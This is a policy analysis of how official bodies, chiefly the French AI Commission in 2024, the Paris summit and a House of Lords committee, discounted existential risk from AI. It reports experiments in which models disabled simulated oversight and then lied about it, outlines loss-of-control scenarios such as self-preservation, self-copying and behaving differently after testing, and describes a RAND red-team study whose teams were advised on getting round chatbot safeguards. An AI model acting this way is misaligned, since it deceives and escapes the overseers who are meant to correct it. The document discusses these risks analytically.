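# Government assessments that discounted existential risk from AI

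## What it means for a government to discount existential risk from AI

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently without control of its own future. Computer scientists have worried about it for decades, and since 2023 governments have had to take a position on it. Several have treated the danger as remote, speculative or a distraction from more useful work. The main cases are an expert commission that advised the French government in March 2024, the international AI summit that France hosted in Paris in February 2025, and the US federal agencies that dropped the language of AI safety during 2025. The officials involved may have been following the evidence, but they also wanted to build up their industries, faced lobbying from companies and, in the American case, wanted to undo the previous administration's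 programme.

### Existential risk, catastrophe and loss of control

A catastrophic risk is less severe than an existential one. It is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that humanity would survive and recover from. If terrorists used an AI model to help make a pathogen and killed ten million people with it, that would be a catastrophe. The attack would be existential only if it killed everyone or if humanity never recovered.

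Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also includes cases where people could regain control, but only at extreme cost. The term does not specify how bad the outcome would be. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), even a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction; the other outcomes include dystopias and the complete marginalisation of humanity. An official who says that AI will not kill everyone has therefore addressed only part of the concern about loss of control.

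The worry goes back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. Its modern form starts from the fact that developers train AI models on examples and cannot fully predict what behaviour the training will produce. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That mistake is harmless in a game. But people who see a danger also argue that a capable agent with almost any goal has reason to gather resources, keep itself running and resist interference, because all of these help it reach the goal. An agent with the wrong goal, enough ability and enough access to the world could then become very hard to stop.

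Some laboratory evidence supports parts of the loss-of-control scenario. Models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Some experts find the catastrophic versions implausible, either because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues, using research published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not cause a loss of control. They added that the length of task an AI agent could handle alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

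### From the extinction statement to Seoul

Two public appeals brought the subject to governments in the spring of 2023, and people often confuse them. The first was the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop.

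The later appeal was less specific. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and records that no leader of Meta had signed. Bengio had also signed the pause letter, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) reported, but agreeing with one appeal does not commit anyone to the other. A government can reject a pause as unworkable and still consider extinction a serious possibility.

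Heads of government soon quoted the sentence. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament that September in her *2023 State of the Union Address* and warned against underestimating "the very real threats". Six weeks later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), where he announced an AI safety institute, a government body that would test advanced models and study their risks.

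Sunak's summit followed at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part, including France, the United States and China, and the UK Government published their agreed text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The participants agreed that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named "unintended issues of control" as one possible source. The declaration does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential", and even at this high point of official concern, governments stopped short of the claim that the scientists had made.

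The emphasis began to shift at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, though less than the titles of its documents suggest. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU listed safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. But the ministers who met the next day were more specific about control than anyone had been at Bletchley. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the EU and twenty-seven countries, including France and the United States, recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency "to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the following summit in France.

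Sixteen companies, including Meta and the French developer Mistral AI, made a parallel promise to publish safety frameworks before the French summit. Each framework would set out which risks the company considered intolerable, and in the extreme case the company would not develop or deploy a model at all, according to the UK Government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

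The host government of the Paris summit inherited this agenda but put other subjects at the centre, which seemed to many of those present like a sudden change of tone. The earlier position was weakly grounded, however. The declarations of 2023 and 2024 are policy statements, in which governments list concerns and intentions without showing how they weighed the evidence. Sunak did publish an analysis of AI's risks with his speech, including one by the intelligence services, but the reason he gave for acting was largely that the developers themselves were warning of these dangers, so leaders had to take them seriously. A government that later dropped the subject was therefore not necessarily reversing a finding of its own.

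### Low, unproven, unimportant or unmentioned

In this report, a government discounts existential risk from AI when it judges the risk negligible, too speculative to act on, or not worth mentioning. These positions are easy to confuse, but they call for different replies.

An official body may judge the risk to be low. This is a claim about probability, so the body should specify the period it covers and give its reasons. In February 2024, for example, a committee of the British House of Lords judged an existential catastrophe from AI highly unlikely within the next ten years. This forecast has the merit that events could prove it wrong, but it leaves open the risk after those ten years.

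Calling the risk unproven describes the strength of the evidence and leaves open how likely the risk is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. It assesses whether each study's test measured the intended property, covered the whole of it, and produced results that would carry over to real use. No study did well on the last point. The paper grades the evidence overall as "weakly plausible" and stresses that this is not an estimate of probability. Responsible researchers may be unwilling to run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties, so the evidence could stay weak even if the danger were real.

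Three of the six authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but a campaigner would be unlikely to choose such a modest grade. They also covered only models available up to mid-2025, which is a more practical limit.

Banners in the main hall of the Paris summit read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. The slogan was a blunt official way of calling existential risk unproven, and it put the burden of proof on those who fear the worst. It gave no estimate of how likely they are to be right, although a reader could easily think it did.

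How likely a government thinks the risk is also differs from how much priority it gives it. Sunak placed a complete loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and told the public not to lose sleep over it, but he founded an institute to study it because the consequences would be incredibly serious if he turned out to be wrong. That position is coherent, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts, roughly and on average, to eight million deaths, though many people distrust such calculations when nobody can say where the probability comes from. Officials may also coherently think the risk is real and still give it low priority, because they see nothing useful to do about it or fear that the remedy would do more harm than good.

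In Paris, US vice-president JD Vance warned that hasty legislation could kill AI and urged Europeans to look at the technology with optimism, according to *France's AI Action Summit* (2025), Laura Caroli's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. His argument was about priorities, and one can accept it while holding any view about the probability of disaster.

Silence about existential risk is the hardest response to interpret, because a government could leave the subject out whatever it believes. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the Paris declaration, and Caroli's analysis for CSIS found that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. A text that so many signatories must accept will lose whatever nobody is prepared to fight for. An omission is informative when there was reason to expect a mention, as there was in Paris. France had endorsed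 the Bletchley passage on issues of control fifteen months earlier, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), found no counterpart to it in the Paris text. This is decent evidence of what the hosts wanted the summit to discuss, but poor evidence of what they believed.

### What each explanation predicts

If officials were sceptical because of the evidence, they would cite studies and reach conclusions close to those of bodies with nothing to gain. They would also change their minds when the evidence changed, whether it pointed to more risk or less.

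The best available standard for comparison is the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that governments commissioned after Bletchley. Its writers decide its content independently and make no policy recommendations. It is an imperfect standard because its chair, Bengio, signed both appeals of 2023. But the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published just before the Paris summit, did not adopt his position. It reported that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some consider it modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. A body that followed the evidence could still agree with the sceptics, but it would have to acknowledge this disagreement and explain why it chose that side.

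Scepticism driven by industrial policy, meaning state action to build up a chosen national industry, would show a different pattern. It would be strongest in countries with large investments at stake and in bodies whose mandate was competitiveness, and it would grow as the stakes grew. France's announcement at the Paris summit of more than €109 billion in investment commitments is consistent with this. But Sunak also wanted investment, and he presented safety as a way to attract it, so economic ambition alone predicts very little. Industrial policy explains scepticism only in a government that expects safety rules to cost its own firms more than they bring in.

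If lobbying was the cause, official positions should match what companies asked for, most closely in details such as the same exemption or phrase appearing soon after a meeting. In the extreme case, called regulatory capture, public decisions come to serve the companies they are meant to govern. Any such explanation has to identify which companies had influence, because they took different public positions. The heads of three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement, but Meta's leaders did not.

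Companies can be suspected of capturing those who warn about AI risk as well as those who discount it. According to Wildeford, Vance saw the push for safety as largely a scheme to benefit "Big Tech". Wildeford thinks Vance is wrong, because large technology companies generally lobby against regulation.

The remaining possible explanation is domestic politics, where a new government rejects the old one's programme. The change should then come with an election, without any new technical finding, and should also affect policies unrelated to extinction. The American refusal to sign the declaration in Paris partly fits this pattern. According to Caroli, the US delegation reportedly objected to the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The text no longer mentioned existential risk, so the refusal cannot be treated as a judgement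 about that risk.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A commissioner may sincerely find the evidence thin, have been appointed to promote growth, and hear mostly from company founders. The explanations also overlap in what they predict. If a state has backed a national champion, industrial policy and lobbying would both lead officials to defend it, so a single speech or report will rarely distinguish between them. Cases where only one factor changes are more useful. If the same ministers, with the same investments at stake, revise their view as models become more capable, the evidence probably contributed. It probably did not if the view changes within weeks of an inauguration and nobody can point to a new study.

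## What the French AI Commission argued in 2024

The French government set up an Artificial Intelligence Commission on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley summit, to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution". The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who headed the board of the École normale supérieure, an elite university in Paris, co-chaired the fifteen-member commission. It delivered its report to President Emmanuel Macron in March 2024. The official English edition, *AI* (2024), makes 25 recommendations and proposes about €5 billion of public spending a year for five years.

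The government had asked how France could catch up, and most of the report is about that. The commission discusses existential risk in an opening part called "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it", alongside common public worries about jobs, art, the climate and the quality of news. Its judgement on whether AI could end humanity takes up a few sentences in a document of about 125 pages.

### How the commission worked

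The commission reported 600 hearings with experts and stakeholders, 23 plenary sessions, 200 unsolicited contacts and 7,000 contributors to a public consultation on the government's Agora app. It described itself as independent of government and parliament, within the mission it had been given. The members gave the text their "general approval", and the commission called the result a "majority consensus".

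That phrase is odd, because "majority" usually implies that somebody seriously objects, which "consensus" usually rules out. The English edition has no dissenting opinions and no annex naming the people heard, so a reader cannot tell whether any member disagreed with the passage on extinction, or whether any of the 600 hearings dealt with it. The number of hearings shows that the commission consulted widely about AI in general, but it is not evidence about this particular question.

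Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher who sat on the commission, presented its work at a conference in Shanghai that July. His slides, *AI impact, futures stakes, and governance* (Varoquaux, 2024), list eight technology executives, four academics and three members from civil society, so about half of the group had a commercial interest in AI.

### The case against being afraid

In its chapter on existential risk, titled "Should we be afraid of AI?", the commission answered no, although "as with any tool, we must be vigilant". It argued that today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity, and that people have feared every technology that changed daily life, with some of those fears being imaginary. It accepted that AI carries risks, which come from its errors, from malicious users and from its effects on society as a whole. But it said that no AI could yet surpass human intelligence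 in all tasks, "let alone" threaten humanity's existence. Because such prospects are "still hypothetical and may never materialize", the commission concluded that they cannot be the "alpha and omega" of French policy. It said they do call for vigilance, and that France should be able to evaluate the most advanced systems so that it can see new risks coming.

The opening claim is true, and hardly anyone disputed it. Even Bengio and colleagues later came to a similar view of the systems of 2025. But people who worry about extinction are mostly worried about systems that do not exist yet. To answer them, the commission needed a reason to think that future systems would also be safe, or that there would be plenty of time to react if they were not. It avoided that question by limiting its claim to "today's" systems. The executive summary uses the same claim to answer "the horror scenarios put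 forward by some", although those scenarios are about the future. It also omits the later sentence saying that the prospect calls for vigilance.

The commission's historical argument is stronger than critics of such comparisons often admit. The commission recalled a baseless fear that the speed of trains would blind their passengers, and reprinted an anti-electricity drawing from 1900. It also acknowledged that railways caused serious accidents, to which the authorities had to respond. Most predictions that a new technology would bring disaster have been wrong, so it is fair to start out sceptical of the next one.

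But the commission chose precedents that favoured its case. The people who signed the extinction statement had compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and the commission responded by comparing it to trains and electric light. No railway accident could have killed everyone. Governments made railways safer by investigating accidents and changing the rules, which only works if people survive the accident and keep the power to change the rules. The absence of any past technology that wiped out humanity also doesn't show that such technologies are impossible. If they were merely rare, we would still see no examples, because nobody would be left to observe one.

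In its introduction, the commission drew a different lesson from the same history. It asked who in 1900 could have anticipated how much electricity would change the world, or that the car would redesign cities and harm the environment, and concluded that it had "no crystal ball". Both lessons are reasonable on their own, but they conflict. If nobody in 1900 could foresee what cars would do, then a failure in 2024 to foresee a disaster from AI is not very reassuring.

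The commission wrote that no AI surpasses humans in all tasks, "let alone" poses an existential threat. This implied that an AI would have to be better than people at everything before it could threaten humanity. Concern about existential risk doesn't require that assumption. An AI system could be far better than any person at breaking into computers, making money and persuading people, and still be unable to fold a shirt. The commission knew that abilities can be uneven in this way, since in a later chapter it cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that the things people find easiest are often the hardest for robots. If he is right, machines could surpass people in several dangerous skills long before they match them in all the others.

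The word "hypothetical" is accurate, and by the distinctions drawn earlier it means that the risk is unproven. The commission gave no probability or time period and did not mention that experts disagree. Its conclusion about priorities also responds to a demand that hardly anyone had made, since even the extinction statement had asked only for the risk of extinction to be one priority among several. One can agree with the commission that this risk should not dominate a national AI strategy and still think that it deserved more than a paragraph.

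### Machines smarter than people

The report's first part ends with a chapter called "Should we prepare for an AI that's smarter than us?" The commission answered yes. It expected models to become able to reason, do mathematics and understand the physical world. It thought that by the end of the decade AI systems would probably be supporting people continuously in every task, at work and at home. The commission also expected machines to overtake humans in more and more areas, though gradually and on an uncertain timetable.

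Thirty pages earlier, the commission had offered reassurance on the grounds that no AI yet surpasses people at everything. Its prediction that this would become less true every year is hard to reconcile with that reassurance. The commission did not reconsider the danger in case its reason for calm stopped being true.

The chapter describes a bad future in which information bubbles weaken democracy, workers find themselves out of place among ever more competent machines, and a few companies or countries hold the best technology and take most of the value. All of these harms come from how people own and use AI. The commission did not discuss whether people could still direct or switch off machines that had surpassed them. In the executive summary, it warned that France might "risk losing control of our future", meaning that France would come to depend on American and Chinese technology.

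The commission's best defense of the omission would be that progress will be gradual, which it thought true "in all likelihood". The only source it cited in that passage is a paper on how to define levels of general AI. Gradual progress would help, because weaker systems would make smaller mistakes first, and engineers and governments could learn from them. But this depends on somebody looking for the mistakes and on the mistakes being visible. A system that behaves well during testing and differently afterwards would not give such a warning. People could also hand over control gradually, by letting AI run more and more things until it became too hard to take them back.

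The commission accepted most of what people worried about AI say about its future abilities. It therefore could not rely on the argument many sceptics make, that AI will never become that capable, and it gave no other reason to expect that humans would stay in charge.

The commission was more willing to speculate about economic growth. It estimated that AI could add €250 billion to €420 billion to France's annual GDP by 2034. For the higher figure, it assumed that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points, as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s. For the lower one, it assumed a rise of 0.8 points, as in the American digital boom around 2000. It also described a scenario in which AI speeds up the production of new ideas as well and permanently raises the growth rate, but said the size of this effect was "impossible to quantify".

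Those exercises are useful, and some difference in treatment is fair because economists have records of earlier booms, while nobody has records of earlier extinctions. But nobody could quantify either the benefit or the danger, and the commission gave the benefit its own scenario and its own curve on a graph while treating the danger as too hypothetical to analyse. On jobs, the commission did original research, comparing 321 French companies that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that did not. It could clearly assess an uncertain question carefully, and it did so for the questions in its mandate, as one would expect if industrial policy set the agenda. This does not show that anyone wanted to suppress the subject of extinction risk.

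### The wrong letter

The commission introduced the fear of extinction by writing that 60 AI experts and world-famous personalities had signed a declaration in spring 2023. According to its summary, they warned that preventing human extinction "caused by out-of-control AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics or nuclear conflict. This is recognisably the Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May, but the footnote cites the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March, which made a different request.

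The number is also wrong, since hundreds of people signed the extinction statement. The statement refers only to the risk of extinction from AI, without mentioning out-of-control AI. That risk could also come from people using AI to build weapons.

The commission's argument does not depend on how many people signed each text, so none of this refutes it. The mistake about the letter still does some damage, because a reader who follows the footnote finds the call for a pause, which is much easier to reject than a request to take a risk seriously. The report's next paragraph adds to the confusion by quoting a survey in which 68% of French respondents, 74% of Americans and 79% of Chinese wanted a pause in AI development. The commission treated these figures as a sign that fascination with a technology goes together with fear of it. It did not state or answer the reasons scientists had for signing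 either text.

The commission was also imprecise about the Bletchley summit. It wrongly placed the summit in London and wrote that "discourses based on existential risks" had prevailed there. It may have been thinking of the speeches, since the declaration avoided such language. Together these slips suggest that the commission relied on a general impression of the debate about existential risk and had not read the main documents closely.

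### One experiment on biological weapons

The commission cited an experiment for only one of its claims about extreme danger. It wrote that generative AI does not appear to make physical, chemical or biological weapons any easier to produce than an online search does. The footnote cites a study by RAND, an American research institute, and the commission relied on the study twice.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether chatbots help people plan an attack. They ran a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the attackers. The four scenarios involved a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region and a private military company. Three teams of three people worked on each scenario. One team could use only the internet, while the other two could also use one of two language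 models and received advice on getting around the models' safeguards. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per person. Three extra teams with different mixes of experience also worked on one of the scenarios with a model's help.

Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaw), judging biological and operational feasibility separately. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores using the geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scores 9 for its biology and 1 for its logistics gets a 3, where an ordinary average would give it a 5. This is sensible because an attack fails if either part fails.

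Plans written with a model's help were not significantly more viable than plans written without one. The models gave some troubling answers, but these mostly repeated what was already on the internet. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the language models of summer 2023.

The RAND study is real evidence, and the commission was right to use it. *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a RAND newsletter item, announced the study on 25 January, and the commission finished forming its views in February. But an experiment with twelve teams can easily miss an effect. In a simple comparison of eight teams with four, a standard test has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is nearly two standard deviations, which would be a very large improvement. The researchers thought that differences between the people in the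 teams probably mattered much more than access to a model. The wording in the report's abstract, which describes no measurable change in the risk, is more cautious than the wording of its main conclusion.

The commission also claimed more than the study showed. The teams only wrote plans, so the study does not show how much AI would help someone doing laboratory work. It covered only biological attacks, while the commission's sentence includes chemical and physical weapons. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they had not measured how far the models fell short of being useful, so the same result could come from a model that was barely too weak or one that was far too weak. They recommended monitoring later models for that reason. The commission reasonably hedged its claim with "appear", but it left out the date of the models, the size of the experiment and the advice to keep monitoring.

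The commission cited the study again in a chapter on open models, which anyone can download and modify, to support the view that they pose no significant additional risk compared with closed ones. The experiment could not show this, because it compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. The participants also used the models through a chat window, so they could not retrain them, which is one of the main things an attacker can usually do more freely with an open model than with a closed one.

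The rest of that argument has the same weakness as the passage on extinction. The commission acknowledged that open models cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70% and make it easier to create sexual images of people without their consent, but said that such models were already circulating. Restricting new open models would "therefore not reduce the risk". This is plausible for abilities that everyone already has, but it does not apply to abilities that only a future model would have, which are the ones that matter when deciding whether to release it. The conclusion suited a country whose leading AI developer, Mistral, had released some of its models openly, and the commission went on to recommend public support for open AI.

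Even a perfect experiment on biological weapons would have tested only whether AI helps people do terrible things. The other half of the subject is whether people can keep control of AI, and the commission cited no research on that question.

### What vigilance meant in practice

The call for vigilance is the commission's main defence against the charge that it ignored the future. In its chapter on existential risk, the commission called for France to be able to evaluate "the most advanced AI systems" and anticipate new risks. Britain's new AI safety institute was doing similar work.

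The emphasis changed in the commission's detailed proposals. The chapter on evaluation begins with chatbots that invent facts, discriminate, leak confidential data or threaten their users. It deals mainly with technical standards and pre-sale checks that products comply with the EU's AI Act. Its example questions for evaluators are what counts as reliable AI in medicine and as unbiased AI in recruitment. It mentions adversarial testing as a promising method that experts had not yet agreed on. It does not propose tests for whether a model can deceive its developers, copy itself or resist being shut down.

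The commission also argued against giving all enforcement of the AI Act in France to a single authority, "like a French 'AI Safety Office'". It preferred to rely on the regulators that already knew each market, with shared technical support. This makes sense for most products, because a medical regulator knows more about X-ray machines than a general AI office would. But under this plan no regulator would specialise in the risk of a general-purpose model escaping human control, because that risk does not belong to a single market such as medicine or banking.

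The budget also indicates the commission's priorities. Its recommendation on evaluation was to receive €15 million over five years out of a total of €27 billion, or about one euro in every 1,800, while its recommendation to build up a European chip industry was to receive €7.7 billion. Factories cost more than testing teams, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The commission also proposed a World AI Organization that would set binding standards and review the state of knowledge, as the UN's climate panel does. That organization, or the European AI Office, which would have its own scientific panel, might have taken on the risks that French regulators would miss, but the commission did not ask either of them to. When it singled out a danger to society as a whole, it chose the concentration of AI in a few hands. It called for a response to that danger through "industrial policy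 and competition", which was also the main subject of its report.

### What the commission can reply

Pause IA, a French campaign group, published a counter-report criticising the commission's text. In the commission's defence, its wording was more careful than the "no" at the top of the chapter. It wrote that today's AI will not end humanity, but made no such claim about future AI. It accepted that AI could create risks "even for humanity as a whole". Its diagram of risks includes "systemic accident" and "critical emergent behavior", meaning dangerous behaviour that nobody designed into the system. It also admitted that some of its proposals would undoubtedly turn out to be wrong, and asked for its measures to be reviewed every year, or twice a year if innovation stayed very fast.

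These are fair points, and it would be wrong to say that the commission denied existential risk. But it did little with the subject after acknowledging it. "Critical emergent behavior" appears in the diagram, but the surrounding text does not explain it. In Shanghai, Varoquaux kept it in his list of risks but put it last, then gave separate slides to misinformation, privacy, discrimination, energy use and the concentration of power. His slides also repeat the comparison with electricity and cars, which brought progress and new dangers, "some fantasized".

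On 26 March 2024, members of both houses of parliament questioned the co-chairs for about an hour and a half. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), the official record, contains no question about extinction or loss of control, and neither co-chair raised the subject. The parliamentarians helped set the tone. Stéphane Piednoir, the senator who presided over parliament's office for science and technology, said in his opening remarks that people should spend less time on science fiction and more on action. He was referring to fantasies of mass unemployment, the replacement of humans and miraculous growth.

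Bouverot, who described the commission's attitude as reasoned optimism, said society had noticed some of the risks of social networks too late and should not repeat the mistake with AI. That principle could have led her to consider existential risk, but the risks she named were social and environmental. When a senator asked about the dangers of AI, mentioning deepfakes and fraud, she pointed to watermarks for AI-generated videos, penalties for fraudulent use and education from nursery school onwards. She also called for research centres on the risks of AI's uses, and mentioned that two Paris universities had just founded an institute for AI and society.

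Aghion came closest to raising the risk of losing control of AI, apparently without noticing. He told the Assemblée nationale that AI could speed up research because it can improve itself. For people who fear a loss of control, self-improvement is one of the main reasons for concern, because a system that makes itself more capable could become too capable for people to supervise. Aghion presented it only as an opportunity for growth. Near the end of the hearing, he described a "great risk" that France would miss out on AI and lose influence in the world.

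## How other official inquiries judged the same danger

The French commission was one of several official bodies that examined the most extreme risks of AI between late 2023 and early 2026. They read many of the same papers and sometimes heard from the same people, but had different mandates. A British parliamentary committee made the most careful sceptical judgement, which it limited to certain time periods. The French parliament's science office reached a conclusion close to the commission's, but for different reasons. The British government's own experts and the International AI Safety Report declined to say how likely the worst outcomes are.

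### The Lords' forecast

The Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British parliament, normally deals with the media, digital and creative industries. In July 2023 it opened an inquiry into large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and asked how they would develop over the next three years. Its thirteen members took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written submissions. They published their report, *Large language models and generative AI*, on 2 February 2024, about a month before the French commission reported.

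The committee concluded that it was "almost certain existential risks will not manifest within three years" and "highly likely" that they would not within ten. It described the overall probability as a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)". It added that the government "retains a duty to monitor all eventualities", but that this must not distract ministers from commercial opportunities and from smaller, more immediate risks.

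The committee's chapter on risk attaches no numbers to these phrases. British intelligence analysts use the same words on a fixed scale, on which "almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90%, and a "remote chance" is 5% or less. On that scale, the committee's forecast would leave a 10 to 20% chance of an existential disaster within ten years, which is well above a "remote chance". The committee can hardly have meant that. The wording shows that the committee was more confident about three years than about ten, but it is too loose to use in calculations.

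In its executive summary, the committee called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated", a stronger judgment than any in its section on the subject. Calling them exaggerated requires some idea of how much concern is warranted, and the committee had found no consensus about the long-term likelihood. The French commission's summary also went further than the chapter it summarized. This matters because busy ministers are more likely to read a summary than the full text.

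The Lords committee took catastrophic risk much more seriously. It took its threshold from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies, which counts more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage as catastrophic. The committee thought AI was not likely to cause such an event within three years, but that nobody could rule it out. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the committee that scientists understood the warning signs of a pandemic but had not agreed on any for an AI catastrophe. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". It asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of how a catastrophe could happen and what the warning signs would be, and wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models.

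Some of the dangers that the committee classed as catastrophic are also steps towards a loss of control. For example, it described future hacking tools that could improve themselves, copy themselves to some degree and move around the internet with little supervision. A government that followed the committee's advice on catastrophes would therefore also have learned a good deal about the risk that the committee called exaggerated.

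### What the Lords' witnesses had said

Unlike the French commission, the committee explained how an existential disaster might happen. People could build extremely capable AI into important systems to gain a political, economic or military advantage, and then lose control. They might gradually hand over decisions to machines they no longer understand, or the machines might pursue goals that conflict with human welfare.

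The committee had several reasons for thinking an existential threat from AI was far off. No existing system could pose one. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had written that current abilities were "meaningfully different" from the ones required. In some surveys, people in the industry put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10%, while other respondents thought it unlikely to arrive and were not concerned. A policy director at Microsoft expected AI safety to mature in the coming years.

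The survey figure supports the ten-year forecast better than the other reasons do. If an existential disaster requires human-level AI, and the chance of human-level AI by 2035 is 10%, then the chance of disaster by then is at most 10%, and lower if people might survive the arrival of such machines. But estimates of when AI will reach human level differ widely. For the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), the Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts. Their dates for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any mental task a person can, ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of it was possible within five to ten years.

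The most useful testimony came on 19 September 2023 from two computer scientists, Phil Blunsom and Stuart Russell. Blunsom was a professor at Oxford and chief scientist of Cohere, a company that sells language models. The committee quoted him as not seeing "a strong existential risk from large language models". In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he goes on to say that he saw no risk strong enough to need a national response like the ones to nuclear proliferation and climate change. His full claim was partly about priorities, but the shortened quotation turns it into a claim about the size of the risk.

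Russell, who teaches at Berkeley and had warned about superintelligent machines for years, agreed with part of this. He said that language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". The biggest missing piece was long-term planning in the real world. The Go-playing program AlphaGo can look 60 to 80 moves ahead, which is enough to beat any human player. A robot may send its motors a thousand commands a second, so looking the same number of steps ahead covers less than a tenth of a second. People get round this by planning at several levels, so they can decide to attend a meeting at the House of Lords without first deciding which foot to move. Russell said that if researchers could give machines this skill, AI would become far more useful and far more dangerous.

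This is a better reason for scepticism than anything in the French commission's chapter, because it specifies an ability that AI lacked, so later readers can tell what would undermine the forecast. But Russell himself found it only mildly reassuring. He told the peers that many groups were making rapid progress on planning, and that some distinguished colleagues thought there might be as little as five years left to work out what to do. He was "a little more conservative", but could not say with any certainty that it would take more than twenty years, and the committee reported only the twenty-year figure.

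It also left out Russell's warning that a disaster might not require a single superintelligent machine. Simple learning programs that sell goods in the same market have learned to keep prices high together without communicating. Russell suggested that AI systems that talk to hundreds of millions of people could similarly make countries slowly more hostile to each other, until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. Lord Griffiths, one of the members, told Russell that this had frightened the life out of him.

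These omissions make the forecast look better supported than it was. But I would not call them a distortion, since even Russell's view was compatible with ten quiet years.

The committee had other reasons for its advice on priorities. It thought the British government had "pivoted too far" towards high-stakes safety and should do more for business and universities. It also took seriously the suspicion that leading developers talk about distant dangers to get rules that keep out competitors. It cited a lawyer and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for the claim that existential risk was a distraction, though the firm had its own commercial reasons to oppose strict rules. The committee did warn, in general terms, that organisations might have an interest in playing risks up or down.

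### The French parliament's science office

The Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques (OPECST) is a body of deputies and senators that advises the French parliament on science and technology. Its report on AI, *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), came out at the end of November 2024, eight months after the government commission's. It has about a dozen pages on existential risk, under a heading that mentions "Terminator" scenarios.

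The three parliamentarians argued step by step. AGI is possible but not certain. Machines that go on to surpass people in everything, which they called the singularity, are less probable than AGI. An existential disaster caused by such machines is less probable again. In the language of probability:

P(disaster) = P(AGI) × P(singularity, given AGI) × P(disaster, given singularity)

With invented figures of 50%, 50% and 20%, the chance of disaster is 5%. The argument is valid for any disaster that requires all these steps, since multiplying by a number below one makes the result smaller. But it shows only that the last event is less likely than the first. That does not make any of them unlikely, and 5% would be an alarming chance of extinction. The formula also omits disasters caused by machines that are dangerously good at a few things and mediocre at the rest.

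Sabatou and colleagues were unsure whether to expect AGI. They wrote that it was fairly probable if scaling laws continued to hold, meaning that models kept improving as developers added computing power and data. But they also wrote that no rational analysis justified predicting AGI in the short or medium term. They collected evidence for both views. Siméon Campos, who represented the French organisation SaferAI, showed them a projection of the computing power of future models up to 2032. The computer scientist Gérard Berry compared AGI to the perfect storage of electricity, a hope that people keep reviving despite repeated disappointment. The press had also just reported that OpenAI's next model was improving less than its predecessors had, though OpenAI's chief executive had denied reaching a plateau.

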